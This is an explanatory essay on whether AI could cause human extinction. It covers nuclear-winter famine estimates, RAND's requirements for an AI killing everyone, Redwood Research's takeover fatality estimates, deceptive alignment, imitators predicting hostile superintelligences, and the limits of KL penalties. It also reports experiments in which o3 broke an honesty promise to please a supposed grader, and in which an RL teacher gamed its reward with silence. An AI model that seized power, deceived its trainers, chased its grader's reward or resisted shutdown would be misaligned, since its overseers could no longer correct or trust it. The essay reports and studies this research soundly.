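Most deaths in a large nuclear war might come from hunger. In a nuclear winter, black smoke from burning cities rises into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, and blocks sunlight for years. Temperatures and rainfall drop, and harvests fail even in countries that took no part in the war.

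About 6 billion people would die of famine after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, according to *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026). An earlier study that Robock worked on estimated more than 5 billion deaths (CU Boulder, *Nuclear war would cause a global famine and kill billions, study finds*, 2022).

The estimate of 6 billion assumes that 150 million tonnes of smoke reach the stratosphere and that international trade stops. It also assumes that people waste no food, use up their stores within months, eat half of their livestock in the first year and then eat the crops that would have fed the other half. Each country's remaining food goes to as many people as it can keep physically active, and the calculation counts everyone else as starving.

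Robock and colleagues think their models probably underestimate the harm, because they leave out radioactive fallout, damage to the ozone layer and the loss of fertiliser, seeds, transport and social order. But the models also assume that all trade stops, which raises their estimate of the harm. Fewer people would starve if countries kept trading and switched quickly to food that needs little light or warmth.

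Scientists also disagree about how much soot burning cities would send into the stratosphere, though most accept that a large amount there would cool the whole planet. Ross (2025) reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that researchers at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons generally don't. He thinks the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons has shaped their scientists' judgement, though he accepts that the uncertainties they point to are real.

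*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review of the evidence by a committee of the US National Academies, gives no death toll. Its summary notes that many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than countries now have. Some also assumed that countries would fire all their warheads, when about half is more likely. The committee proposed a baseline of 2,000 warheads for future research on a large war between major powers. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

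Even if the estimate of 6 billion deaths is right, about 2.2 billion people would survive the famine. Reducing 8.2 billion people to fewer than 5,000 takes about 21 successive halvings, and a famine on this scale amounts to about two of them. A disease that then struck the survivors would still have to kill about 99.9998% of them to leave fewer than 5,000.

One catastrophe could leave people unable to cope with a second. The RAND report warns that several attacks together would be more dangerous than any one alone, and that a small surviving population might die out in a later natural disaster that humanity could withstand today. ÓhÉigeartaigh similarly describes a world too damaged by nuclear war to divert an asteroid, but he considers extinction "a very high bar" even for several threats combined.

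### The four requirements

The RAND team concluded that an AI would need four things to kill everyone. People using AI as a weapon would have to meet most of the same requirements, though some would be easier for them to meet.

| What an AI would need | Would people using AI need it too? |
|---|---|
| The aim of causing extinction | Yes, but it would be their own aim |
| Control of the physical systems involved | Yes, though they could do some of the work themselves |
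| The ability to get human help and avoid detection | They would need secrecy, but less persuasion |
| The ability to carry on without people | Usually, if they wanted no survivors at all |

Very few people seem to have the first of these. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that carried out nerve agent attacks and hoped to wipe out humanity. But the cult meant to spare its own several thousand members. On Vermeer's estimate, that could have been enough people for the species to recover. A group could kill billions of people without wanting or causing extinction.

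The fourth requirement is the hardest for present systems to meet. Data centres need electricity, spare parts and technicians, which would all run out as society collapsed. According to the RAND report, the infrastructure AI depends on would almost certainly shut down before an AI could reach the last isolated communities. The AI would need robots able to run power stations and make repairs, or some other way to manage without human workers.

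Human attackers would have a similar problem. To kill everyone, they would have to survive the disaster, hunt down the other survivors and then die themselves, or else leave the last stage to machines that could operate without them. The climate scenario might be an exception, since nobody could hide from it. Otherwise, extinction by weaponisation would eventually require an AI almost as self-sufficient as one that had escaped human control. Weaponisation is therefore a more plausible route to mass death than to extinction.

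Vermeer thinks that someone could plausibly build an AI that met all four requirements, perhaps without intending to. He still opposes halting AI development, because people care a great deal about its likely benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. That is a judgement about weighing benefits against risks, and the study's findings about warheads and pathogens don't settle it. He recommends investing in AI safety research, reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving surveillance for pandemics. The last three would make extinction less likely whether the attacker was a person or a machine.

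### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory replied that RAND had used the wrong threshold. Conquerors rarely begin by killing everyone. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. That was about 0.013% of the population, far below the 99.99994% needed for extinction. The same share of the world's population today would be about a million people. Once an AI had won control, it could kill everyone by any means and at any pace. It might also need less force than an army, since it could manipulate what people believed or hire them to do its work.

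The reply is right that RAND's obstacles matter most while people can still resist. After a takeover, an AI would no longer need to hide, and an isolated town would only delay it. It might not need to aim at killing everyone, because it could destroy the conditions people need to live while pursuing something else. RAND found extinction implausible unless somebody intended it, but it was considering a world in which people could still notice a disaster and try to stop it.

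An AI would still have to meet the other two requirements, controlling physical systems and replacing the workers who keep it running.

Using Rotterdam as an example also assumes much of what needs to be shown. The German army had already invaded and could occupy the country, whereas an AI without soldiers or robots would need people to police other people. Most Dutch citizens could expect to survive the occupation. People who thought an AI meant to exterminate them would have much less reason to surrender, although the AI could conceal its intentions. The occupation ended after five years because foreign armies defeated Germany. No outside army could rescue a whole planet, so this part of the comparison favours the Observatory.

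The reply shows only that extinction could follow a takeover. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the chance of extinction at about 25% if misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power. It defines extinction as the death of every human within 300 years as a result of the takeover. The expected share of people killed is higher, at about half, because many could also die in cases where some survive.

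The largest part of that 25%, about 15 percentage points, comes from industrial growth. AI systems might keep building factories and power plants until the Earth was uninhabitable, for example because the waste heat boiled the oceans. But sparing people would probably slow the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI systems could eventually use, so even a faint preference for human survival might be enough to make them do it.

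Redwood Research thinks it about 85% likely that the AI systems would have such a preference and that, if they did, there is about a 20% chance it would fail to protect people. It might fail if the systems were impatient or were competing too fiercely to cooperate. This gives about a 68% chance that a faint preference would exist and be enough to protect people. The chance of survival is higher still because the systems might care more than faintly about humans, or growth might be slower. The rest of the extinction risk comes from killing during the takeover, which adds about 5 percentage points, and from systems that actively want people dead, which add about 4.

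These are guesses from notes presented as low-effort and very speculative. Some of the reasons for expecting AI systems to spare people are exotic, such as aliens rewarding them for it. One commenter who accepted the outline of the argument put the chance that the systems would care even a little at no more than 10–15%, which would make extinction much more likely.

The disagreement has a large effect on forecasts. Carlsmith originally estimated a 5.4% chance that AI would permanently disempower almost all of humanity by 2070. The probability of extinction by this route would be about 1.4% if extinction followed in a quarter of those cases, and about 4.9% if it followed in nine out of ten.

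## Whether a next-word predictor would try to take over

Redwood Research's estimates apply only after AI systems have seized power. Whether a system built on an LLM would try to seize it depends partly on what its training rewarded. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction of human writing, a task in which power has no obvious use, but RL rewards results, which power often helps to achieve. Today's systems go through both, so an argument that holds for a pretrained network may not hold for the released product.

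### The argument that imitators are safe

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that an AI trained only to imitate people would very probably not cause human extinction, however advanced it became. An LLM that has only been pretrained is roughly such an imitator, because it is trained to copy human actions, in this case the tokens people wrote.

Their main argument is that an AI that took control of humanity and then let it die out would be a terrible imitation of a person. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would let everyone die. Training shrinks the differences between what the network does and what people did, so better training should make this behaviour less likely.

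Cohen (University of California, Berkeley) and Hutter (Google DeepMind) also answer six opposing arguments. According to most of these, a network needs a goal-directed part to predict people well, and that part could use the network's output to pursue its own goals. They call Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 version the Attention Director Argument.

Suppose a network has to predict the next word of a recipe. It can't give equal weight to everything it has learned, so some part of it has to choose what to focus on, such as the ingredient list or the writer's habits. That part's goal is to make the prediction accurate. By instrumental convergence, control over the world's resources would help, since covering the planet in computers might make the predictions very accurate. According to the argument, the part that directs attention would recognise this and try to take control.

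Cohen and Hutter call this part the subagent. To pursue any goal, it needs a model of what its choices affect. Cohen and Hutter compare two possible models.

| | Model N | Model M |
|---|---|---|
| What a choice affects | The rest of the calculation, until the prediction comes out | A physical computer on Earth and, through it, the outside world |
| Does it fit past experience? | Yes | Yes |
| What it needs besides knowledge of the world | Very little | A rule linking every possible choice to the state of one particular machine |

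Both models fit because engineers build computers so that a calculation disturbs nothing outside it before it produces its output, so none of the subagent's choices has ever visibly affected the world in that time. What happens after the prediction comes out doesn't affect its accuracy, so the subagent doesn't need to model it. Cohen and Hutter then apply Occam's razor. A learner will probably settle on the simpler of two models that explain the past equally well, and a subagent with Model N would not see the outside world as something it could change.

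One objection is that Model M requires no extra knowledge, because to predict people the network must already know a great deal about the Earth, which contains the computer it runs on. Cohen and Hutter reply that choosing between options requires knowing what would happen under each of them, including the ones the subagent rejects. Facts about the Earth cover only what actually happens. Under Model M, the subagent would need a rule that takes each option, alters one machine in its picture of the Earth to match, and works out the consequences. It has never needed such a rule. It might discover the connection if some unusual calculation made a chip interfere with a nearby device, but hardware designers work hard to prevent such interference.

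This seems right for a network that only predicts a fixed body of text. The gap between the two models may be smaller for an LLM trained on many explanations of how LLMs run in data centres, but the connection still doesn't improve its predictions. The reply fails for agents. When developers use RL to train an LLM in a tool loop, the LLM edits a file and then receives the edited file as input at the next step, which Model N cannot explain.

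In a related argument, Yudkowsky claimed in 2023 that a system able to simulate people planning must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter answer that a plan inside an imitator does nothing by itself. For example, a simulated plan to manufacture computers produces none unless somebody sends the emails and pays the bills. In an agent, though, the program surrounding the LLM is built to carry out what it proposes.

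### Pretending during training

Deceptive alignment is the possibility that a system behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later. Evan Hubinger and others described it in 2019. In the version that applies to imitators, a subagent with its own goal predicts human behaviour accurately throughout training. Accurate predictions give the training algorithm little reason to change the network's weights, so the goal survives. After release, the subagent stops imitating people and pursues its own goal.

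Cohen and Hutter object that the subagent would need beliefs that imitation gives it no reason to form, because it needs to understand only the current calculation to predict well. It would have to see itself as part of a program that will continue to exist, expect its outputs to change its own weights, and anticipate a later period in which those outputs affect the world.

They also argue that the subagent would contribute little in the meantime. Another part of the network has to work out what a human would do, since training requires that output. The subagent only approves the result, which they say takes no intelligence. Training would therefore tend to replace it with a fixed "yes", or to put its weights to better use, such as spotting exceptions. The subagent couldn't protect itself, because its only safe move is to approve, and it can't control how training changes a large number of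 weights by always making the same move.

Cohen and Hutter don't consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on how engineers design the network. Their point about beliefs is also weaker for recent LLMs, whose pretraining text contains many descriptions of how companies train, test and release LLMs. More fundamentally, they are defending only imitators. They point out that the examples in the 2019 paper were all RL agents, so people who cited it against imitators were applying it too broadly. The original worry still applies to an LLM that has been trained with RL.

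### Whom an LLM imitates

Grilo (2024) shared an earlier version of the paper in a forum post with the same title. In the comments, Matthew Barnett objected that nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to, so history provides "zero data" on what people would do if they suddenly had the power. Grilo replied that people care less about extra wealth once they have plenty, and that a ruler who killed everyone would have nobody left to praise them. Barnett, however, said he would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take $10 trillion without broad consent if they could get it and spend it.

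Barnett is right about control, but the claim about extinction is easier to defend. Even tyrants usually want people to rule, and Barnett is fairly confident that the vast majority of people would not want to kill everyone. Human motives are therefore better protection against extinction than against takeover. Barnett thinks imitators are probably safe, but only because he doubts that imitation would make them extremely powerful.

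An LLM, however, learns from nearly everyone who has published text, so it isn't limited to one person's abilities and can combine a chemist's knowledge with a programmer's. It also works faster than either, and its operator can run thousands of copies at once. No human writer has been in that position, so the training text can't show how a faithful imitator would behave in it.

Another commenter, Geoffrey Miller, pointed out that some people do want humanity, or most of it, to die. Grilo answered that such people will not be training the leading models, which imitate people in general. But an LLM imitates whatever writer the text suggests, rather than an average person, so it will continue a murderer's diary as a murderer might. Suppose that one writer in a million would welcome extinction, and that an LLM imitated humanity perfectly, reproducing writers in exactly those proportions. A service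 handling a billion conversations a day would then imitate such a person about a thousand times a day. Nearly all of those conversations would be harmless, because wanting extinction is different from planning it, and because developers train chatbots to keep to one helpful character.

Imitation can also give an LLM goals that seem ordinary. People in stories and memoirs usually try to stay alive, so an LLM continuing a story about a machine facing shutdown may have the machine resist. If the LLM is running as an agent, the resistance it writes may include commands that a computer carries out.

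### Predicting dangerous authors

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat a pretrained LLM as a predictor of the text that would appear in its training data. Much like Cohen and Hutter, they think a pure predictor makes each prediction as accurate as it can and doesn't rearrange the world to make later predictions easier. They write that it would never turn the Earth into a supercomputer unless it was predicting an agent that would.

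The exception could matter a great deal, because the text a predictor has to continue may not come from a human. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess probably came from exceptional human players. By 2022, it almost certainly came from a computer. In the same way, the more impressive the work a user asks for, the more likely a predictor is to infer that an AI produced it. When Hubinger and colleagues had a version of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, write an article on the future of AI, it ended by stating that an AI writer was the author. (Its later training may have biased it towards this answer.)

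Suppose, for illustration, that one document in 1,000 comes from a hostile superintelligence and the rest come from people. One in 100 of the superintelligence's documents contains what looks like a complete solution to the AI alignment problem, compared with one in a million human documents. If a user's prompt begins with such a solution, the chance that the superintelligence wrote it rises from 0.1% to about 91%. An accurate predictor would then usually continue the document as the superintelligence would, perhaps with advice designed to mislead the reader.

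A next-word predictor could write what a hostile superintelligence would write even if no such superintelligence exists, as long as the predictor gives some probability to one. The predictor doesn't have to be superintelligent itself to be dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries hard to write exactly what a hostile superintelligence would write. Nobody should trust that researcher's advice, and hundreds of such researchers might be a serious danger.

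Cohen and Hutter discuss a similar idea from a story by the writer Gwern Branwen, in which an LLM comes to treat its own actions as the origin story of a world-conquering AI. They reply that a human author can say that a character takes over the world but can't write a plan that would work, so an imitator couldn't either. That is a good answer when the predicted author is human, but if the author is a superintelligence, an accurate predictor would make the plan as good as it could.

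Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking only for work that humans would do in a world without powerful AI. But people want AI to do things humans can't, and those requests are the most likely to suggest a non-human author to the model. Hubinger and colleagues were also unsure whether "predictor" still best described an LLM after RL from human feedback. RL has since become a much larger part of training, so this danger probably applies less to current products than to the pretrained networks they are built on.

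### What a KL penalty allows

Cohen and Hutter do not extend their reassurance to RL agents that plan over the long term. They think the risk of extinction from these agents is much greater, because training aims to make them as competent as possible rather than human-like. However, developers start RL from the pretrained imitator and often add a penalty that grows as the model departs from it. They hope the model will gain competence and keep the imitator's good behaviour.

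The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If β(a) is the probability that the original model gives to an action a, and π(a) is its probability after RL, then:

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) × ln(π(a) / β(a))

The sum covers every possible action. Suppose the original model would answer a question with silence one time in 100 and the new model always does. The penalty is ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6 nats. If the original model would be silent one time in 10,000, the penalty is about 9.2 nats, only twice as large. An action with zero probability in the original model would carry an infinite penalty, so it stays impossible after RL.

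*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell, 2025) explains why penalizing an RL agent for departing from the original model may not be enough. The original model only approximates the people it learned from. Perhaps no operator at a power plant would ever disable the main alarm, but a careful imitator gives that action a small probability because its limited data can't rule it out. The penalty for disabling the alarm is then finite, so an RL agent can stay close to the imitator while doing something the operators would never do.

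The problem is worst in situations that have never come up before. One hypothesis is that the operators always behave normally. Another is that they behave normally until the plant first loses contact with headquarters, and then do whatever earns the most reward. Both fit the records perfectly. An ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every hypothesis a computer could express, can penalize the second only for being more complicated. The penalty is a factor of two for each extra bit of program needed to express the hypothesis, so if the second takes Δ extra bits, the imitator must give it at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.

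Theorem 1 in the paper turns this into a ceiling on what bad behaviour costs. Let U be the agent's measure of success, ξ the imitator, h the history so far and E an event that has never happened before. Once E happens, then for any level of success v below the maximum, some policy π does better than v and has a penalty, in bits, of at most:

KL(π‖ξ) ≤ d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(h))

K is the length of the shortest program that computes the expression in brackets, and d is a small constant for the code that searches through possible policies. The last term accounts for a number that the search needs, and a convenient choice of v can keep it short. A simple event and a goal such as "add up the rewards" both take very little code. The bound holds however safely the humans behaved.

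If the right-hand side were 1,000 bits, the imitator might assign the behaviour a probability as low as 2^−1000, which has about 300 zeros after the decimal point. The agent would still incur a penalty of only 1,000 bits, once, which averages a thousandth of a bit per action over a million actions.

Collecting more data barely helps. Fewer simple events remain unprecedented as the records grow, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur rises more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to the trouble self-driving cars have with unprecedented road conditions, even after training on enormous datasets.

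They tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open LLM. One copy played a teacher and was trained with RL, while another played the student. A small separate model scored the positivity of the student's replies from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the teacher had a fixed KL budget per conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The teacher used most of the budget in the first few turns. After that, the original model assigned high probability to further silence, so continuing it used almost none of the budget. The teacher also stopped leaving blank lines between turns, which made room for more turns. A budget of 10 nats was enough for this strategy only some of the time. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, chose the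 original model's conversations over the 20-nat teacher's in about 89% of comparisons, and over the 10-nat teacher's in about 85%.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly ignores a student's apologies in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent behaved much less like real teachers than like the model of them.

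A teacher who says nothing is far less serious than a takeover, and the experiment did not test the theorem's assumption that the most rewarding policies are generally simple. The theorem also concerns an ideal imitator that no computer could run. It shows that a dangerous policy can exist within the distance the KL penalty permits, but not that training would find it. In practice, the theorem means only that a KL penalty can't by itself guarantee that an RL-trained model stays as restrained as the people it first imitated. Developers who use a weak penalty, or none, have even less assurance.

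The paper proposes a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of its plausible hypotheses. If three hypotheses put the chance that an operator would disable the alarm at 2%, 1% and zero, the cautious imitator uses zero. When the hypotheses disagree too much for it to act, it requests human help. With high probability, a KL limit around this imitator would be at least as strict as one around the people it imitates. Nobody has yet found a practical way to build it.

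### Reward-seeking

A model that earns high reward in unintended ways is reward-hacking. A reward-seeking model works out what its grader (the process that scores its outputs) will reward and tries to produce it. Meinke (2026) gives an example of each in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A game-playing agent that spun its boat in circles to collect points was reward-hacking, but it had no concept of a grader. A model that could cheat on a programming test but refrains because the grader might notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as its developers wanted.

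The second case is hard to detect, because a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model do the same thing whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by further training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. If the copies then behaved differently in line with the grader's supposed preferences, the model was responding to what it had learned about the grader. The team didn't state the preferences in a prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

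They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but it could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Gap |
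|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents about a grader that rewarded finishing barely changed how often the late version broke promises, while the documents about honesty nearly eliminated broken promises. Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's supposed preferences also influenced coding style more, on average, as the run progressed. The relative influence of other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to reward-hack raised the average shift towards the grader's supposed preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

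This is good evidence that RL can make a model's behavior depend more on its grader's supposed preferences, but not that it always does. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find it. That was one person's course project on a different model, so it hardly refutes the o3 result, but the effect may depend on the amount or kind of RL. The versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied were also not the product OpenAI released.

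A likely reason for the difference between training runs is how common a behaviour is at the start and how much reward it earns. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics to combine the two. The logarithm of a behaviour's odds rises at a rate proportional to its advantage in reward over the alternatives. For a constant advantage, going from one in a million to an even chance therefore takes only about twice as long as going from one in a thousand. With a constant fitted to a single run, a related equation predicted gains in reward across 318 runs fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79. The method also predicted whether particular misbehaviours would grow or shrink under different rewards. Starting out rare is weak protection for the same reason as in the KL theorem, because the cost of rarity is logarithmic. (A behaviour so rare that the model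 never tries it during training can't earn any reward, however.)

Training on varied tasks may favour reward-seeking in particular. Suppose a behaviour's odds rise tenfold in each round where it earns reward. A trick that works on only one kind of task starts at odds of 1 to 10, while reward-seeking, or working out what the grader will reward, starts at 1 to 10,000 but works on every kind. After six rounds on one kind of task, the trick is far ahead, at 100,000 to 1 against 100 to 1. If the six rounds instead cover six kinds of task, each with its own trick, each trick reaches only 1 to 1, while reward-seeking still reaches 100 to 1.

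*Physics of RL* reaches this conclusion with a more careful toy model, in which enough variety in training can make up for a very low starting probability. If real training works the same way, the training that makes LLMs more general would also tend to make them reward-seekers. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and others, offers a general framework for testing such arguments by measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

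Developers would struggle to train away reward-seeking, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward gets full marks, which leaves the training algorithm nothing to correct. Højmark and colleagues expect problems where nobody is grading, where the grader makes mistakes, or where the model could take over the grading process. They also distinguish models that value reward for its own sake from models that pursue it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding retraining, but their test can't tell the two apart.

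How far ahead a reward-seeker looks matters more for takeover. A model that cares only about its score on the current task might tamper with the tests, but it would gain nothing from controlling the world next year. Cohen and colleagues' argument for extreme danger concerns agents that want reward over a long future and could secure it permanently only by removing people's ability to interfere. The o3 experiments, which involved coding tasks and broken promises, did not measure how far into the future the model cared about reward. Training on tasks that last for weeks would give a model more reason to plan that far ahead.

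## Tests of reasoning, planning and general intelligence

An AI with strong reasons to seize power might still be unable to do it. It would have to plan against people trying to stop it and change the plan when something went wrong. In 2023, many people thought that no program built to predict the next word could ever do this.

### The sceptics of 2023

*Does artificial intelligence threaten human extinction?*, a June 2023 TechTalks essay, argues that LLMs guess the next word, which is "just not sufficient to take over the world", and that a larger LLM would still do the same. It compares concluding that a computer reasoned because it printed a correct solution to concluding that a robot shot Lincoln because he is dead. The computer could have produced the same words by following patterns in text that already contained similar solutions. According to the essay, LLMs have at best what psychologists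 call crystallised intelligence, the use of what one already knows, and lack fluid intelligence, the ability to work through a new problem. It also argues that LLMs could never exceed human intelligence, because everything they know comes from human writing or human feedback.

The point about Lincoln is logically sound, since a correct answer doesn't prove that a model reasoned, especially when thousands of web pages discuss the exam. But it isn't convincing when the problem is new and there is no answer to copy. It also matters less for safety than it seems to, because a plan that works is dangerous whether or not the process behind it counts as reasoning.

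The claim that LLMs cannot exceed human ability applies only to pretraining. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns from outputs that pass a test, even if no human wrote them. In 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, which was not an LLM, learned chess entirely by playing against itself and beat the strongest chess program of the time.

In a 2023 essay on Noahpinion, Noah Smith based his argument partly on what LLMs could not do. He wrote that they couldn't do physics or play Go, and that engineers who wanted those abilities had to build a different model. He also saw no way for an LLM to control a robot, because robots don't act on text. Later that year Google DeepMind published RT-2, a model that controls a robot arm by writing the arm's movements as strings of numbers, the same way it writes words.

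Smith has since changed his mind about much of this. In his 2026 essay on Noahpinion, he is much more worried about a catastrophe that kills people than he was three years earlier. He still thinks an AI could not yet survive without humans, because it lacks long memory and robots are too crude to mine minerals, make chips and build more robots. These objections are narrower and easier to test than "all they do is talk".

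### Compounding errors

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used a simple formula in his talks in 2023 to argue that LLMs could not produce long, reliable answers. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer somewhere it can't recover from. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then:

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If the chance of error per token, e, is 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens has about a 37% chance of being correct. For 1,000 tokens, the chance is about 0.004%, or one in 23,000. LeCun thought that only a major redesign could fix this. If the formula described real agents, they would be no threat, because a plan to take over the world would take far more than 1,000 tokens.

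The formula assumes that errors are independent, but real errors cluster. A model may be reliable on familiar tasks but consistently fail on a few hard ones. The formula also treats every error as final, but an agent that writes faulty code can run it, read the error message and try again. These differences have a very large effect, even if the average error rate stays at 1% per step.

| What happens to the errors | Chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly |
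|---|---|
| They are independent and final | 0.004% |
| They all fall in the hardest tenth of tasks, at one step in ten | 90% |
| They are independent, but the model repairs 99 in 100 | 90% |
| A checker rejects every wrong step and the model tries again | Nearly 100%, after about 1,010 attempts at a step |

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues describe a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, making every move correctly. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, it takes at least 1,048,575 moves. The system asked a small OpenAI model for one move at a time, and repeated each question until one answer was ahead of the others by a fixed number of votes.

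Voting works because it shrinks the error rate so quickly. If a model is right with probability p, and the system waits until one answer leads by k votes, the chance of choosing the right move is at least:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, the system would choose wrongly about once in 100 million moves and would finish the puzzle about 99% of the time. These rates hold only if the votes are independent, but a model that misunderstands the puzzle will make the same mistake every time. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out.

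LeCun was right that mistakes accumulate when nobody catches them. His formula describes tasks with no feedback well, but it is a poor fit for tasks where wrong steps soon become obvious.

### Models of the world

Researchers can also test Gary Marcus's claim that neural networks lack explicit models of how things work. An agent without such a model could not foresee the effects of its actions.

Kenneth Li and colleagues looked for one in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a small network, of the same type as an LLM, only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. After training, it predicted an illegal move only about once in 10,000 tries. They then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to work out the contents of each square from the first network's internal activity. The probe got only 1.7% of squares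 wrong.

A probe may find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also altered the activity that seemed to represent one square, as if the piece there had changed colour. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This is strong evidence that it had built something like a board inside itself because that helped it predict the next move.

Gurnee and Tegmark did similar work on real LLMs in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They found that a simple linear formula could estimate a place's latitude and longitude fairly well from the activity its name produced in Meta's Llama 2 models.

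Other networks predict well without any coherent model. Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks almost always proposed legal turns and found valid routes. But when the team reconstructed the street map that the directions implied, it contained many streets that don't exist, some of which would have had to pass above others. Closing 1% of the streets cut one network's accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. Vafa and others later trained a network that predicted the orbits of planets well. But when they trained it further to estimate the forces involved, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

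Training on prediction can therefore produce either a sound model of the world or a patchwork of shortcuts that passes the same tests. The difference appears when conditions change, which matters a great deal for an AI takeover because people who noticed an attack would try to obstruct it. However, the networks in the Othello, taxi and planet experiments were tiny by current standards, and each was trained on only one kind of data. A modern agent can also write down its model of a situation and correct it, which those networks could not do.

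### Planning puzzles

Early LLMs were poor planners. In 2023, Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues tested them on Blocksworld, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. GPT-4 solved about a third of the problems. It apparently relied on familiar wording, because it solved almost none when the team kept the logic the same but replaced the ordinary words with arbitrary ones, so that "pick up" became something like "attack".

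The following year they tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first model to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. It solved 98% of the ordinary problems, 53% of the disguised ones, and only 24% of longer problems that took 20 to 40 steps. Conventional planning software solved all of them.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, drew far more attention. The team gave such reasoning models increasingly hard versions of four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. The models did better than ordinary LLMs at medium difficulty, but past a certain level of difficulty their success rate fell to zero. As they approached that level, they wrote less reasoning, even though they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi barely helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in that puzzle, but it failed within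 about five in a less famous one about carrying groups of people across a river in a small boat under restrictions.

Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote partly as a joke and which had mistakes of its own, but he made two serious criticisms. The team had marked models wrong for failing to solve some river puzzles that had no solution, and a full list of moves for the largest Hanoi puzzles would not fit in the permitted output. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves, models wrote correct ones.

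Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then repeated the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). A model easily solved river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs of passengers, as long as a solution existed. But it still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when it had to give only a few moves at a time, so the output limit did not fully explain the difficulty.

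A small, constant error rate can make accuracy collapse suddenly as puzzles get larger, so a collapse doesn't necessarily mean that reasoning has stopped. A model that got one move in a thousand wrong and never corrected itself would solve a Hanoi puzzle with 7 discs (127 moves) about 88% of the time, one with 10 discs 36% of the time and one with 13 discs 0.03% of the time. Such an error rate wouldn't explain the shorter reasoning, or mistakes in the first few moves of an easy puzzle. The Apple study is good evidence that the models of early 2025 were unreliable at following long procedures by hand, but weak evidence about what an agent with a computer can do, because such an agent would write a program to solve the puzzle.

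### Unfamiliar games

Old puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi are a poor test of fluid intelligence because LLMs' training data contains so much about them. The researcher François Chollet devised the ARC-AGI tests to try to avoid this problem. The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and puts an agent into simple games it has never seen, with no instructions, so it has to find out by experiment what its actions do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games.

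ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the organisation's standard test program in September 2026, and 99.9% in a program suited to OpenAI's models. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It did this by turning each game into a compact set of logical rules, written in its own shorthand, which it used to track events and plan moves. These rules are the kind of explicit model that Marcus found missing, although they were in GPT-6 Astra's written working and may not have been in its weights.

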